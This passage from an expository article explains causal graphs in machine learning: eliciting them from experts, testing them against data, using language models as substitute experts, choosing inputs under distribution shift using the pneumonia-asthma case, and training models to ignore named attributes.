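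The patients came up with 60 factors. Because of their suggestions, the final graph includes medication side effects and trauma later in life as common causes, and inconsistent care and pacing (spreading out activity to manage pain) as mediators. The final graph has 18 confounders, whereas the five published studies each adjusted for one to eight. But the patients ran out of time to put their factors in order, and the researchers decided which ones to keep.

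A developer with the pneumonia budget could combine the cheaper parts of these designs: short individual interviews, one meeting and an outside reviewer. But none of these projects could measure how accurate its graph was, because nobody knows the true graph.

### What experts get wrong

Researchers study experts' mistakes using benchmark graphs whose arrows they treat as correct. One of these, Asia, has eight variables and eight arrows, and describes lung patients who may have smoked or travelled. In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people which of its variables cause which. Some people gave confident answers to almost every question, while others' confidence varied widely. People also disagreed much more about some pairs of variables than others. Lin, Wei and colleagues warn that confident answers are not necessarily accurate,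 so a developer should not simply follow the most assertive person.

People can mistake a correlation for a cause. De Paepe and colleagues point out that people with poor executive functioning might develop chronic pain more often simply because they are older. They criticise an earlier study by Giusti and colleagues, which used a method meant for prediction but described executive functions as "shaping" pain. It may help to ask an expert what would happen if somebody changed only one variable, because that question is about an intervention rather than a pattern the expert has noticed.

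Experts also leave out variables. Participants in the English workshop, for example, left out six of the 15 confounders. Omissions do the most harm when the missing variable is a common cause, because its effects may then appear to cause one another.

Failures to separate direct from indirect effects come partly from how the expert is questioned. Suppose smoking causes respiratory disease only by damaging the lungs. An expert asked only whether smoking causes respiratory disease will correctly say yes. If the developer then draws an arrow from smoking to disease, the graph will be wrong, because it will show a direct effect that doesn't exist. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Order*, prove that this can happen even with an expert who never makes a mistake.

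They also give a formula for the number of wrong arrows. It takes the number of variables each variable affects, directly or indirectly, subtracts the number it affects directly, and adds up the results. In a chain of five variables, the first affects four others, the second three, the third two and the fourth one, which makes ten effects. Only four are direct, so a perfect expert's answers would produce six wrong arrows.

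Vashishtha and colleagues therefore propose asking for *causal order*, a sequence in which every cause comes before its effects. In the chain of five, the perfect expert's answers give the right order despite the six wrong arrows. Smoking comes before respiratory disease whether or not anyone has thought of lung damage. Statistical methods can then use the order to narrow down the possible arrows. If no common cause is missing, the order is also enough to choose which variables to adjust for when estimating an effect.

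For the pneumonia patients, an ordering of the variables would place asthma before intensive care and intensive care before death, but it would not show whether asthma also harms patients by a route that does not pass through intensive care. The hospital needs to know this, so the doctors still have to discuss individual arrows while considering all the variables.

Real experts can also contradict themselves. Their answers to separate questions may form a loop, in which A causes B, B causes C and C causes A, so the variables have no causal order. Vashishtha and colleagues reduce this problem by asking about three variables at a time and forbidding loops among the three. Each pair comes up several times with a different third variable, and they keep the majority answer. This requires more questions. Ten variables make 45 pairs but 120 triplets, which would take eight hours at four minutes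 each.

The researchers tested both methods on 15 people with undergraduate training in science or engineering but none in causality. Across four small benchmark graphs, asking about pairs produced loops in two, while asking about triplets produced none. With triplets, the average number of wrong arrows fell from 4.67 to 1.67 on the easiest graph, but only from 11.67 to 11.33 on the hardest. Even these gains may be overstated, because the researchers resolved conflicting triplet answers by consulting the correct graph, which nobody drawing a new graph would have.

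### Choosing the next question

The full pneumonia records contain too many pairs of variables to ask about them all. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) presents a method that chooses questions one at a time. It starts with a large set of candidate graphs, usually derived from data, and weights each by how probable it is.

For any pair of variables, the expert can answer that the first directly causes the second, that the second directly causes the first, or that there is no direct link. The method allows for mistakes by treating the answer as the result of two uncertain steps. The probability that the expert believes there is a link is *p*. If the expert believes there is one, the probability that they point it from the first variable to the second is *q*. The three answers have probabilities *pq*, *p*(1 − *q*) and 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9, these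 probabilities are 72%, 8% and 20%.

Each candidate graph has its own *p*, which is higher if the graph contains a strong link between the two variables, and its own *q*, which is higher if that link runs from the first to the second. Two other settings represent how reliable the expert is. After each answer, the method multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability of that answer under that candidate, then rescales the weights so they add up to one.

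The method next asks a question on which the candidates disagree and the expert is likely to be reliable. Suppose two equally probable candidates remain and two yes-or-no questions are available. The expert would say yes to the first question with a probability of 90% under one candidate and 10% under the other, and to the second with a probability of 50% under both. The overall chance of a yes is 50% for either question, so a method that picks the question with the most uncertain answer could not choose between them. But a yes to the first question would change the candidates' weights from 50–50 to 90–10, while any answer to the second would leave them unchanged.

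This *expected information gain* is the uncertainty of the answer when predictions are averaged over all candidates, minus the average uncertainty of the answer under each candidate. The expected gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the first question and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the second.

Bonilla and colleagues tested the method on measurements of 11 proteins in 853 human immune cells, using a published network of 17 arrows as the correct answer. After 40 questions, the candidate graphs had about 14 fewer wrong arrows on average than at the start. On a larger problem with 50 genes, the results of the method and its rivals dipped after the first few questions, but the method was clearly ahead by 100 questions. It also matched or beat simpler methods when the experts were unevenly reliable, biased towards one direction or very noisy.

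However, all these experts were computer simulations that based their answers on the reference graphs. The results show that the method chooses questions well, but not that doctors make the kinds of mistakes it assumes. Eleven proteins also form only 55 pairs, so 40 questions is not many fewer than asking about every pair.

The researchers prove that the method eventually settles on the correct graph, or on one that data cannot distinguish from it, under two conditions. The correct answer must always be the one the expert is most likely to give, and the method must keep asking about every doubtful pair. A doctor who believes something false would break the first condition, and repeating the question would make the method more confident in the mistake. The researchers also warn that experts' errors may be correlated, as could happen if the experts trained in the same place.

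The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs* (2023) uses a type of graph that can represent them, and still treats experts as fallible. A single graph may not fit everyone. For example, one hospital might send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care while another does not. Björkman, Loria and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery of Mixtures*, propose a way to choose questions when the population contains groups with different graphs.

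### Testing the graph against data

A missing arrow implies that two variables are independent once certain others are held fixed. The pneumonia graph has no arrow from delay to intensive care. If the doctors are right, patients of the same age, severity and asthma status should go to intensive care equally often whether they came early or late. Suppose the hospital starts recording intensive care and collects the following figures, invented for this example, for 800 patients in their sixties without asthma.

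| Severity on arrival | Came early | Came late |
|---|---:|---:|
| Less severe | 30 of 300 in intensive care (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Severe | 50 of 100 (50%) | 195 of 300 (65%) |
| All | 80 of 400 (20%) | 205 of 400 (51%) |

The bottom row is consistent with the graph, since late arrivals were sicker and the graph includes that path. The results for less severe patients also fit. But the gap among severe patients is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.6. If the graph were correct, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such samples.

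The test cannot identify what is wrong. Staff might give priority to people who have been ill for longer, in which case the graph needs another arrow. Or "severe" might be too broad a category, and the late arrivals in it might be sicker than the early ones. The developer has to take the result back to the experts.

The comparison must hold age fixed because of the disputed arrow. Severely ill patients who came early are often that ill for another reason, such as old age. If staff also treat older patients differently, comparing patients of all ages would show a link between delay and intensive care even if delay had no direct effect.

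*Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery* (Ankan and Textor, 2025) turns this exchange between data and experts into a repeated procedure. Software uses independence tests to find pairs of variables where an arrow seems to be missing or unnecessary, and the expert decides what to change. According to Bonilla and colleagues, this procedure beat data-only methods in Ankan and Textor's simulations if the expert got the direction of an arrow right at least two times out of three.

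*From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) gives experts less influence over the graph. The PC algorithm, a standard method, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link when the two variables test as independent with some set of others held fixed. With little data, the order of these tests matters, because removing a false link early reduces the number of later tests that might wrongly remove a true one. In Guess2Graph, an expert guesses the graph, and the algorithm first tests the links that the expert thinks are false. The guess affects only the order of the tests, and links are still removed based on the test results.

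With enough data, the method finds the right links however bad the experts' guesses are, as long as standard assumptions hold, including that no common cause is missing from the data. The researchers tested it on samples of 100 cells from the protein data and scored the graphs by F1, which combines the share of proposed links that are real with the share of real links found. Their more flexible version's F1 rose by more than 30 percentage points as simulated experts became more accurate. Experts who did worse than chance lowered performance by about 8%.

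Clivio, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts*, instead train a classifier to predict whether the expert or a statistical method is right about the direction of an arrow. The classifier learns from pairs of variables on which the two disagree. In tests with simulated experts who knew some subjects better than others, combining the expert and the statistical method outperformed either alone. But training the classifier requires pairs whose true direction is already known, and a hospital may have few of these.

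It makes sense to let data overrule experts when the data can settle the question. But developers consult experts about spurious signals mainly because experts know things that the data do not contain. Several kinds of error can go undetected no matter how many tests developers run on observational data, which are records of what happened without an experiment.

Researchers often can't tell the direction of an arrow from data alone, because a mediator and a confounder can produce the same pattern. Clivio and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, data can only narrow the choice to a group of graphs that imply the same independences.

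Independence tests also cannot refute a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, because such a graph implies no independences. So experts who keep every doubtful arrow are being cautious, but they also make their graph harder to test.

Data may also fail to show that a graph is wrong when a variable wasn't recorded. Without a column for intensive care, a graph in which asthma itself protected patients would have fitted the old pneumonia data as well as the doctors' graph did.

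Even a correct graph can fail a test because of how patients entered the records. If asthma and old age each make people more likely to be admitted with pneumonia, the two may be correlated among admitted patients even though neither causes the other. A graph that correctly has no arrow between them would then fail a test of whether they are independent, and a developer who added the arrow would introduce an error.

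Accurate predictions do not prove that the arrows are right either. *Urinary tract infections in children* (Ramsay, Mascaro and colleagues, 2022) describes a graph drawn with clinicians, who then reviewed a written description of every arrow. The team simplified the graph into a working model and fitted it to 431 episodes of suspected infection. The model predicted whether a urine sample would grow *E. coli* with an AUC of 0.86. This is useful for diagnosis, but a model with some arrows reversed could have predicted equally well.

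### Language models as substitute experts

Language models can answer thousands of questions about causes at little cost, so researchers increasingly use them in place of experts. Clivio and colleagues note that language models are mostly effective at putting variables in causal order but far less reliable at judging whether one directly affects another. The models may do well on common sense or insurance but struggle with physics or specialised medicine. Their answers can also change with the wording, for example when a question uses "influence" instead of "cause".

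*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) limits the damage from an expert's mistakes by using the expert only as a tie-breaker. A language model could also fill this role. The method combines several causal graphs and accepts a link if more than half of them contain it. It asks the expert about links with less support and links whose direction the graphs disagree on, up to a maximum number of questions.

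Vashishtha and colleagues tested language models on a 20-variable version of the COVID-19 graph that Mascaro and colleagues had drawn with their experts. When they asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, about two variables at a time, its answers formed more than 1,000 loops. When they asked about three at a time, its answers formed no loops, and the resulting order of the variables agreed with every arrow in the experts' graph. The model's graph still differed from the experts' by 30 arrows. GPT-4, a stronger model, also produced many loops on the larger graphs when asked about pairs. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but a better model cannot determine whether an effect is direct if the question leaves out the variable in between.

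A language model may also have seen the benchmark graphs during training. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) addresses this by disguising the descriptions of the variables. For each network, it merges 18 answers, three from each of three models (from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) at each of two levels of detail. The models give separate probabilities for whether a link exists and which way it points, and the method combines these with what it learns from data. Merging repeated answers reduces random errors, but it does not correct a mistake that all three models learned from similar texts.

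*Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* also allows for unreliable answers. It uses a type of graph that can leave ambiguous links open, and revises the graph as new batches of data arrive. Hiremath and colleagues used guesses from Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, to order their tests on the protein data. The result was roughly 10 percentage points better than the methods without its guesses, and also better than the guesses alone.

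Using a language model to draft causal graphs is probably safer than using it to replace experts. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026), a paper on improving hospital care, uses a language model to draft a separate graph for each patient, a task that would take people far too long. The model first reasons about how the patient's illness progressed, then lays out the events on a timeline, and finally produces a formal graph, which the system checks for errors. For the pneumonia records, a language model could draft the graph, suggest missing common causes and write out a reason for each arrow before the doctors meet.

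A language model would be less reliable on matters that nobody has written about. A current model would probably explain the asthma rule correctly, because the case is famous. But unless somebody provides the information, the model cannot account for the fact that one hospital's staff send certain patients straight to intensive care, or that its technicians put a metal token in the corner of each X-ray.

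## Using the graph to choose a model's inputs

After experts have drawn and checked a graph, the developer must decide how to use each column of the data. The developer can give the model only the columns that cause the outcome, or remove only those whose link to the outcome is likely to change. The developer can also keep a column but force its effect to run in one direction, or let experts redraw the effect by hand.

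### The case for keeping only causes

A model that uses only causes as inputs should lose less accuracy when it is used in a new hospital. Old age makes pneumonia more dangerous in every hospital, but a tag is correlated with pneumonia only as long as a hospital tags its sickest patients.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the theory behind this idea before testing it. Imagine an opponent who can set the inputs to any values but cannot change the process that produces the outcome. The developer chooses a prediction rule *f*, and the opponent then chooses the conditions *Q* under which *f* does worst. The developer wants the rule with the smallest worst-case error:

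minimise over *f* the maximum over *Q* of the average of (*Y* − *f*(*X*))²

The best rule predicts the outcome from its direct causes, using their actual effects on it. If a rule gives any weight to another feature, the opponent can make its error arbitrarily large by changing that feature enough. The causal rule's error never exceeds the random variation in the outcome that the direct causes don't explain.

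This result assumes that the inputs include every direct cause, that the process producing the outcome stays the same, and that new settings differ only in the values of the inputs. The pneumonia records break the first assumption because they omit intensive care. Some methods make similar assumptions but do not need an expert's graph. For example, *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that searches data from several settings for short rules whose errors do not depend on the setting.

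### How large a shift has to be

Protection against the worst case has a price, which a small invented example can measure. *X* causes the outcome *Y*, and *Z* is an effect of *Y*, such as a laboratory reading that rises as a disease gets worse:

*Y* = *X* + *e*

*Z* = *Y* + *u*

Here *e* and *u* are independent random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Predicting *Y* from *X* alone leaves an error of *e*, so the average squared error is 1. The average of the two inputs, (*X* + *Z*)/2, equals *Y* + (*u* − *e*)/2, so using the anti-causal feature *Z* as well halves the average squared error to (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

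Suppose the machine at a new hospital gives readings that are *d* higher. The prediction then moves by *d*/2, which adds *d*²/4 to the squared error.

| Shift in *Z* | Error using *X* alone | Error using (*X* + *Z*)/2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.75 |

Dropping *Z* reduces the error only if the shift exceeds √2 (about 1.41) times the standard deviation of the noise. How often shifts happen also matters. If one hospital in ten has a shift of 3 and the rest have none, keeping *Z* gives an average error of 0.725, compared with 1 for dropping it. But the error at the affected hospital is 2.75, so a developer who cares most about the worst-served patients would drop *Z*.

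The developer can also keep *Z* but give it a small weight. If the developer expects a shift of about 2 but does not know its direction, putting one-sixth of the weight on *Z* and the rest on *X* gives an error of 0.83, which is lower than the error in either column of the table. Dropping a feature entirely makes sense mainly when nobody can put a limit on the shift.

### Removing only the links that will change

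Whether a link is causal does not determine whether it will change between settings. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, ask the modeller to mark each variable in the graph whose mechanism is likely to differ between settings. The simplest way to use these marks is to search for a set of columns whose relationship to the outcome does not depend on any marked mechanism, and drop the other columns.

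Sometimes no useful set of inputs is safe. In one example, a model diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which nobody recorded, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. Hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin. A model given both columns would treat aspirin as a sign of smoking, which would make its predictions unreliable at a hospital with a different policy. Dropping aspirin does not solve the problem, because the policy also affects who feels pain. The only safe choice is to use neither column and give every patient the average risk.

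Their alternative, *graph surgery*, uses aspirin to interpret the pain but not as a clue to smoking. In an invented example, 10% of a clinic's patients have lung cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of those without it have chest pain. With aspirin, the figures are 40% and 5%. For a patient in pain who takes no aspirin, the method gives a cancer risk of (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 31%. For a patient in pain despite aspirin, the same calculation with 40% and 5% gives 47%. Neither risk depends on how doctors decide who gets aspirin.

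The method assumes that the graph is right and that the experts have marked everything that will change. It also requires calculating the relevant probabilities from the recorded columns, which is not always possible when some variables are missing. When these conditions hold, the method allows for changes of any size.

Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same trade-off as in the calculation above. In simulations of the aspirin example, ordinary regression was more accurate near the training conditions, but its error grew quickly as the prescription policy moved away from them. They also predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, using a graph they drew themselves, and tested each model on a season left out of its training data. Graph surgery had the lowest error in three of eight tests, but in another its error was 54.8, compared with 47.7 for ordinary regression. A method that drops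 unstable columns did much worse in some tests, with twice the error of ordinary regression in one. Anchor regression, which assumes that shifts are limited in size, matched or beat ordinary regression in all eight.

An effect of the outcome can be a safe input. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) consider a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom looks different in a population with another skin tone. In their simplified version, the causes alone give a squared error of 1, and adding the unaffected symptom lowers it to 0.5 whatever the size of the shift, so a developer who kept only the causes would double the error without gaining any protection. With both symptoms the error is 1/3 + *t*²/9, where *t* is the size of the shift, so even the affected symptom is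 worth keeping until *t* reaches about 1.22.

### Sixteen real tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested whether models generalize better when their inputs are causes of the outcome. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on some groups of people and tested them both on new people from those groups and on people from other groups.

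They sorted the features after consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. They called a feature "causal" only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A larger "arguably causal" set also included features whose effect on the outcome is plausible but uncertain, and features that may be both causes and effects. They called a feature "anti-causal" if the outcome almost certainly affects it and it is unlikely to affect the outcome.

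One task was to predict whether a person has diabetes, with racial groups as the settings. Of the 25 features, only four counted as causal: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The arguably causal set had 17 features, including those four. Obesity, diet and exercise were in this set but didn't count as causal, because people with diabetes may change their diet or gain weight from insulin treatment. Six features were anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attacks and strokes, and the cost of treating it encourages people to get health insurance.

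The main results came from 42,000 trained models, ranging from collections of decision trees to neural networks. Allowing for statistical error, models that used every feature were the most accurate on all 16 tasks, in the training groups and in new ones. Models that used the arguably causal set likewise did at least as well on every task as models that used the causal set. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

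Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy clearly dropped less between old and new groups with all features than with causal features alone. The drop was smaller with causal features only for deaths in hospital, where the model was stable because it predicted the more common outcome. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new groups in all five tasks that had them, even though anti-causal features did extremely badly on their own in two of those tasks.

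The researchers also checked whether their own sorting of the features explained the results. They moved single features in and out of the sets, and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. They found exceptions in only one task, which was predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. In that task, models did better in new groups without the column that named the skill being tested, such as rounding, which is one of the clearest causes in the study. Software that tries to find causes from data did not help. One algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

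Nastl and Hardt argue that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, so they do not think these findings refute it. Their causal sets may omit direct causes, and causes can work differently in different places. Smaller classes, for example, improved teaching results in Tennessee but did much less in California. The theory also concerns the worst case, so another model can do better when shifts are mild. In their own simulations, models using causal features did better only after a strong shift. They add that if a new group has only a different mix of the same kinds of people, the best prediction for each kind stays the same, and a model with all the features is likely to come closest to it.

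They conclude that supporters of causal methods need to find real datasets where the methods work, and suggest predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a candidate. Their study is strong evidence against discarding every feature that is not a cause of the outcome. It is much weaker evidence about removing a known shortcut, because they sorted features by whether each one causes the outcome, not by whether anyone expected its link to the outcome to break.

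### Replies and follow-up work

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) attributes the results to unrecorded confounders. For instance, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. When policies differ between states, the link between income and food stamps also differs, even though income is a cause of receiving them. Other features can then improve predictions because they carry indirect information about the policies.

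Their measurements on eight datasets fit this explanation. The features, the outcomes and the relationship between them all differed across groups, as they would if a hidden confounder had changed. But a real change in how the causes affect the outcomes would produce much the same differences.

Averaged over the eight datasets, one tree-based method correctly predicted the outcome for 69.9% of people in new groups when it used causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. Nearly all the gain came from adding features that might be causes. Three of the other four methods did slightly worse with all the features than with the arguably causal ones. If experts remove only features with no plausible effect on the outcome, the model may therefore lose little accuracy.

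Work on intensive care supports the same conclusion. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents a model that uses only causal variables and proves that this choice is best in the worst case. When the researchers trained on patients aged 75 or younger and tested on older ones, the causal-only model did well, but a version that added the non-causal variables did even better.

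A graph can still help in building features. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to choose how to combine existing columns into new ones. On American survey data, its models kept 91% to 95% of their performance when applied to another state or a later year. In two of those three tests, features from a rival system that used only correlations did worse than the original columns. In artificial tests, the best rivals lost three to four times as much performance as *CAFE* did, though the researchers had designed the shifts in those tests to leave the causal mechanisms intact.

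### Fixing a direction or editing a curve

An expert who knows whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted outcome can rule out the opposite effect without removing the feature. Suppose a model's estimated risk of death is 10% for patients in their sixties, 14% for those in their seventies and 12% for those in their eighties. Isotonic regression, a standard method, finds the closest sequence that never falls. If the groups are of equal size, it replaces the last two figures with their average, giving 10%, 13% and 13%. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, uses such a constraint to correct a pneumonia model's estimates for patients over 100.

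The constraint assumes that the effect never reverses within the range where it applies. It also prevents the model from learning real reversals that the expert does not know about.

Experts have more freedom with a *generalized additive model*, the kind of readable model that exposed the asthma pattern for the second time:

log-odds of death = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + …

Log-odds express probability in a form that lets contributions be added. An expert can redraw the curve for any *f* without altering the others. A readable model can also be as accurate as a less readable one. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.854 for the additive model and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

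*Interpretability, Then What?* describes a physician using the paper's tool to edit such a model, which predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, based on records of 26,564 patients. The model's risk curve for body temperature was roughly U-shaped, as expected, because both fever and a very low temperature are warning signs. The physician smoothed out a peak at 96°F that made no physiological sense. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors delay treatment while they wait to see whether medicine lowers the fever. The physician flattened that dip, fearing it would make sick children look healthier than they were. The physician also required that the predicted risk never fall as temperature rose from 104 to 105.5°F, a constraint that would have been wrong for the whole U-shaped curve.

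The tool recalculates accuracy after every edit, both overall and for subgroups such as women. It also shows which other characteristics are common among the affected patients, because an edit aimed at old people, for example, will affect more women than men. Users can undo any change and record their reasons. However, the accuracy scores still come from the old data, so a correct edit may lower them.

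### Why deleting asthma does not repair the model

Keeping only causes would not have removed the asthma rule, because asthma is a cause of death in the doctors' graph. Graph surgery would not have produced a safe model either. The way the hospital decides who goes to intensive care will change, and that change affects the outcome through a missing variable, because the hospital did not record who went. The method can then use only effects of the outcome as evidence, and none of the 46 features is an effect of death. It would stop without an answer, which is at least a correct warning.

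Deleting the asthma column seems simpler, and an invented example can test whether it works. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma. Under current care, 5% of the asthmatic patients die, compared with 11% of the others. Without special care, 20% of the asthmatic patients would die. Wheezing, one of the 46 features, occurs in 80 of the asthmatic patients and 90 of the others. For simplicity, wheezing has no effect of its own.

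A model trained without the asthma column would predict a lower risk for patients who wheeze, because 8.2% of them die, compared with 10.9% of the rest. Asthmatic patients who wheeze would get a predicted risk of 8.2%, far below the 20% they would face at home. The deletion would also harm the 90 patients who wheeze but do not have asthma. Their predicted risk would fall from 11% to 8.2%, although they never received the special care.

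Caruana therefore advises developers to keep suspicious features during training and edit the model afterwards. With the asthma column present, the asthma term absorbs the effect of the special care, so the model does not learn to treat wheezing as protective. Removing the term after training gives every patient in the example a predicted risk of about 10%. That is better than 8.2% for the wheezing patients, but only half of the 20% risk that matters when deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home.

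A direction constraint has the same limit. If the developer requires that asthma not lower the risk, but the data suggest that it does, the closest permitted effect is zero. If the developer applies the constraint during training, the model can also learn the pattern from wheezing instead, as it did when the asthma column was missing.

Caruana and colleagues list other options that the developers of the 1990s neural networks had. They could have left asthmatic patients out of the training data. The special care those patients received would then not have affected what the networks learned about wheezing, but the networks would have learned nothing about asthma. The developers could also have relabelled every asthmatic patient as having died, but this would have treated intensive care as death and greatly exaggerated the risk.

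A proper fix must raise the asthma term to match the risk asthmatic patients would face without special care. That figure might come from a hospital that treats asthmatic patients like everyone else, or from doctors' estimates. Recording who received intensive care would help to estimate it, but the model could not use intensive care as an input, because nobody knows when a patient arrives whether they will receive it. Other terms need checking too, because the sickest patients also went to intensive care, so the records may understate how dangerous severe pneumonia is without it.

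### When to drop a feature

Before considering accuracy, the developer should find out whether the model may use the feature. If the law forbids it, or the people responsible for the system have decided that it is unfair, the shift calculation is irrelevant. The data scientists who tried the editing tool said it was common to change features and settings to satisfy regulators. Reddy and colleagues likewise argue for more informative features only when those features do not carry sensitive information.

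A permitted feature should be dropped if the damage from likely shifts outweighs the information it adds to the other features. In the example with *X* and *Z*, this happens when the average squared shift exceeds 2. Experts can rarely supply this number, but they can explain what maintains a link and whether it will hold at the new site. A hospital tag depends on local habit and adds no medical information, so it should be dropped. A symptom that follows from the biology of a disease should usually be kept, even though it is not a cause. Doubt about whether a link is causal does not justify dropping a feature if nobody can think of a reason the link would change.

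A few labelled cases from the new setting can help with doubtful features. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed to choose reliably between two models grows in inverse proportion to the difference in their errors, so a difference of 0.05 requires roughly ten times as many cases as a difference of 0.5. In their simulations of medium-sized shifts, eight labelled cases gave clearly better results than four.

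These cases must come from the conditions in which people will use the model. Cases from a hospital that still sends asthmatic patients straight to intensive care would favour the asthma rule. Deleting a barred feature's column may not be enough, because a model can often reconstruct the feature from other columns, as it did with asthma and wheezing.

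## Training a model to ignore a named attribute

An expert can say that an attribute, such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken or the sentiment of a product review, should not affect a model's answer. The developer can't delete that attribute like a column in a table, because clues to the hospital can appear almost anywhere in the image and sentiment depends on words throughout the review. The developer can instead add a *penalty* to the training error, a term that grows as the model's predictions depend more on the attribute.

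### What it means to ignore an attribute

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the goal precisely. Let *Z* be the attribute and *X*(*z*) the input as it would have been if *Z* had the value *z*. A model *f* is *counterfactually invariant* to *Z* if

*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′

Suppose a model predicts from a review's text whether readers will vote it helpful, and the developer wants the model to ignore sentiment. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should then leave the prediction the same.

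Developers usually cannot train on this definition directly, because nobody has the review that the same customer would have written after a bad experience. People can write such variants by hand, but this takes time. Veitch and colleagues instead derive a pattern that an invariant model's predictions must show in ordinary data, and penalise departures from it. The pattern depends on whether the input causes the label or vice versa.

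Readers vote on a review after reading it, so when a model predicts votes from the text, the text causes the label. If the votes and the sentiment are correlated because of a common cause, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of sentiment across all reviews. When a model instead predicts whether the product is clothing, the label causes the text, because people who buy boots write about boots. An invariant model's predictions must then be independent of sentiment among reviews with the same label.

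An invented example shows why the two tasks need different penalties. A shop has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews. Clothing accounts for 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones. One model uses only words about the product and always identifies clothing correctly.

A second model predicts whether a review is helpful, and answers "yes" whenever the review is detailed. Half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are detailed. Reviews of books are more positive than reviews of other products, and they also get more helpful votes, whatever they say. As a result, readers find 90% of the detailed positive reviews helpful, 60% of the detailed negative ones, 40% of the short positive ones and 10% of the short negative ones. The table shows the share of reviews for which each model answers "yes".

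| Task and reviews compared | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clothing: all reviews | 30% | 70% |
| Clothing: reviews of clothing | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing: reviews of other products | 0% | 0% |
| Helpfulness: all reviews | 50% | 50% |
| Helpfulness: helpful reviews | 69% | 86% |
| Helpfulness: unhelpful reviews | 14% | 31% |

Neither model uses sentiment, but their predictions can still differ between positive and negative reviews. The clothing model's predictions have the same distribution for both only among reviews with the same label, while the helpfulness model's do only when all reviews are compared, regardless of label. Among helpful reviews, the helpfulness model's predictions differ by sentiment because the negative ones are less likely to be about books, so more of them were voted helpful for their detail.

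Suppose the developer used the wrong penalty for the clothing task and required the model to answer "clothing" at equal rates for positive and negative reviews, across all reviews. To answer "clothing" for half of each group, the model would have to mislabel 100 positive reviews of other products and 100 negative reviews of clothing. It would need to use sentiment to choose which reviews to mislabel, so the penalty would train it to use the attribute it was supposed to ignore.

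### The penalty and its test on reviews

The penalty measures the distance between two sets of predictions. Comparing their averages would not be enough, because a model that always gives 0.5 has the same average as one that gives 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Veitch and colleagues use the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares the averages of many functions of the predictions and takes the largest gap. With a suitable set of functions, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The training objective is

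prediction error + *λ* × distance

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the helpfulness task, the distance is between the predictions for all positive and all negative reviews. In the clothing task, the developer measures it separately for each label and adds the results.

The researchers tried both penalties on Amazon reviews, using BERT, an early language model from Google. They used star ratings as a stand-in for sentiment and arranged the data so that ratings correlated with the labels. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives and measured how much the predictions changed. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions more stable in both tasks. In the clothing task, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps.

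They also tested the models on reviews in which the correlation was weaker or reversed. The plain helpfulness model did worse than chance when the correlation was strongly reversed. Models with the matching penalty held up best, although they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

A similar result came from a task in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. The people who wrote the sentences often used words such as "not" to create contradictions, so those words became a shortcut. The writers started from the label, so the label caused the text. Applying the penalty within each label greatly improved worst-group accuracy with little loss in overall accuracy, while applying it across all examples did not help. But too strong a penalty made the model give the same answer every time.

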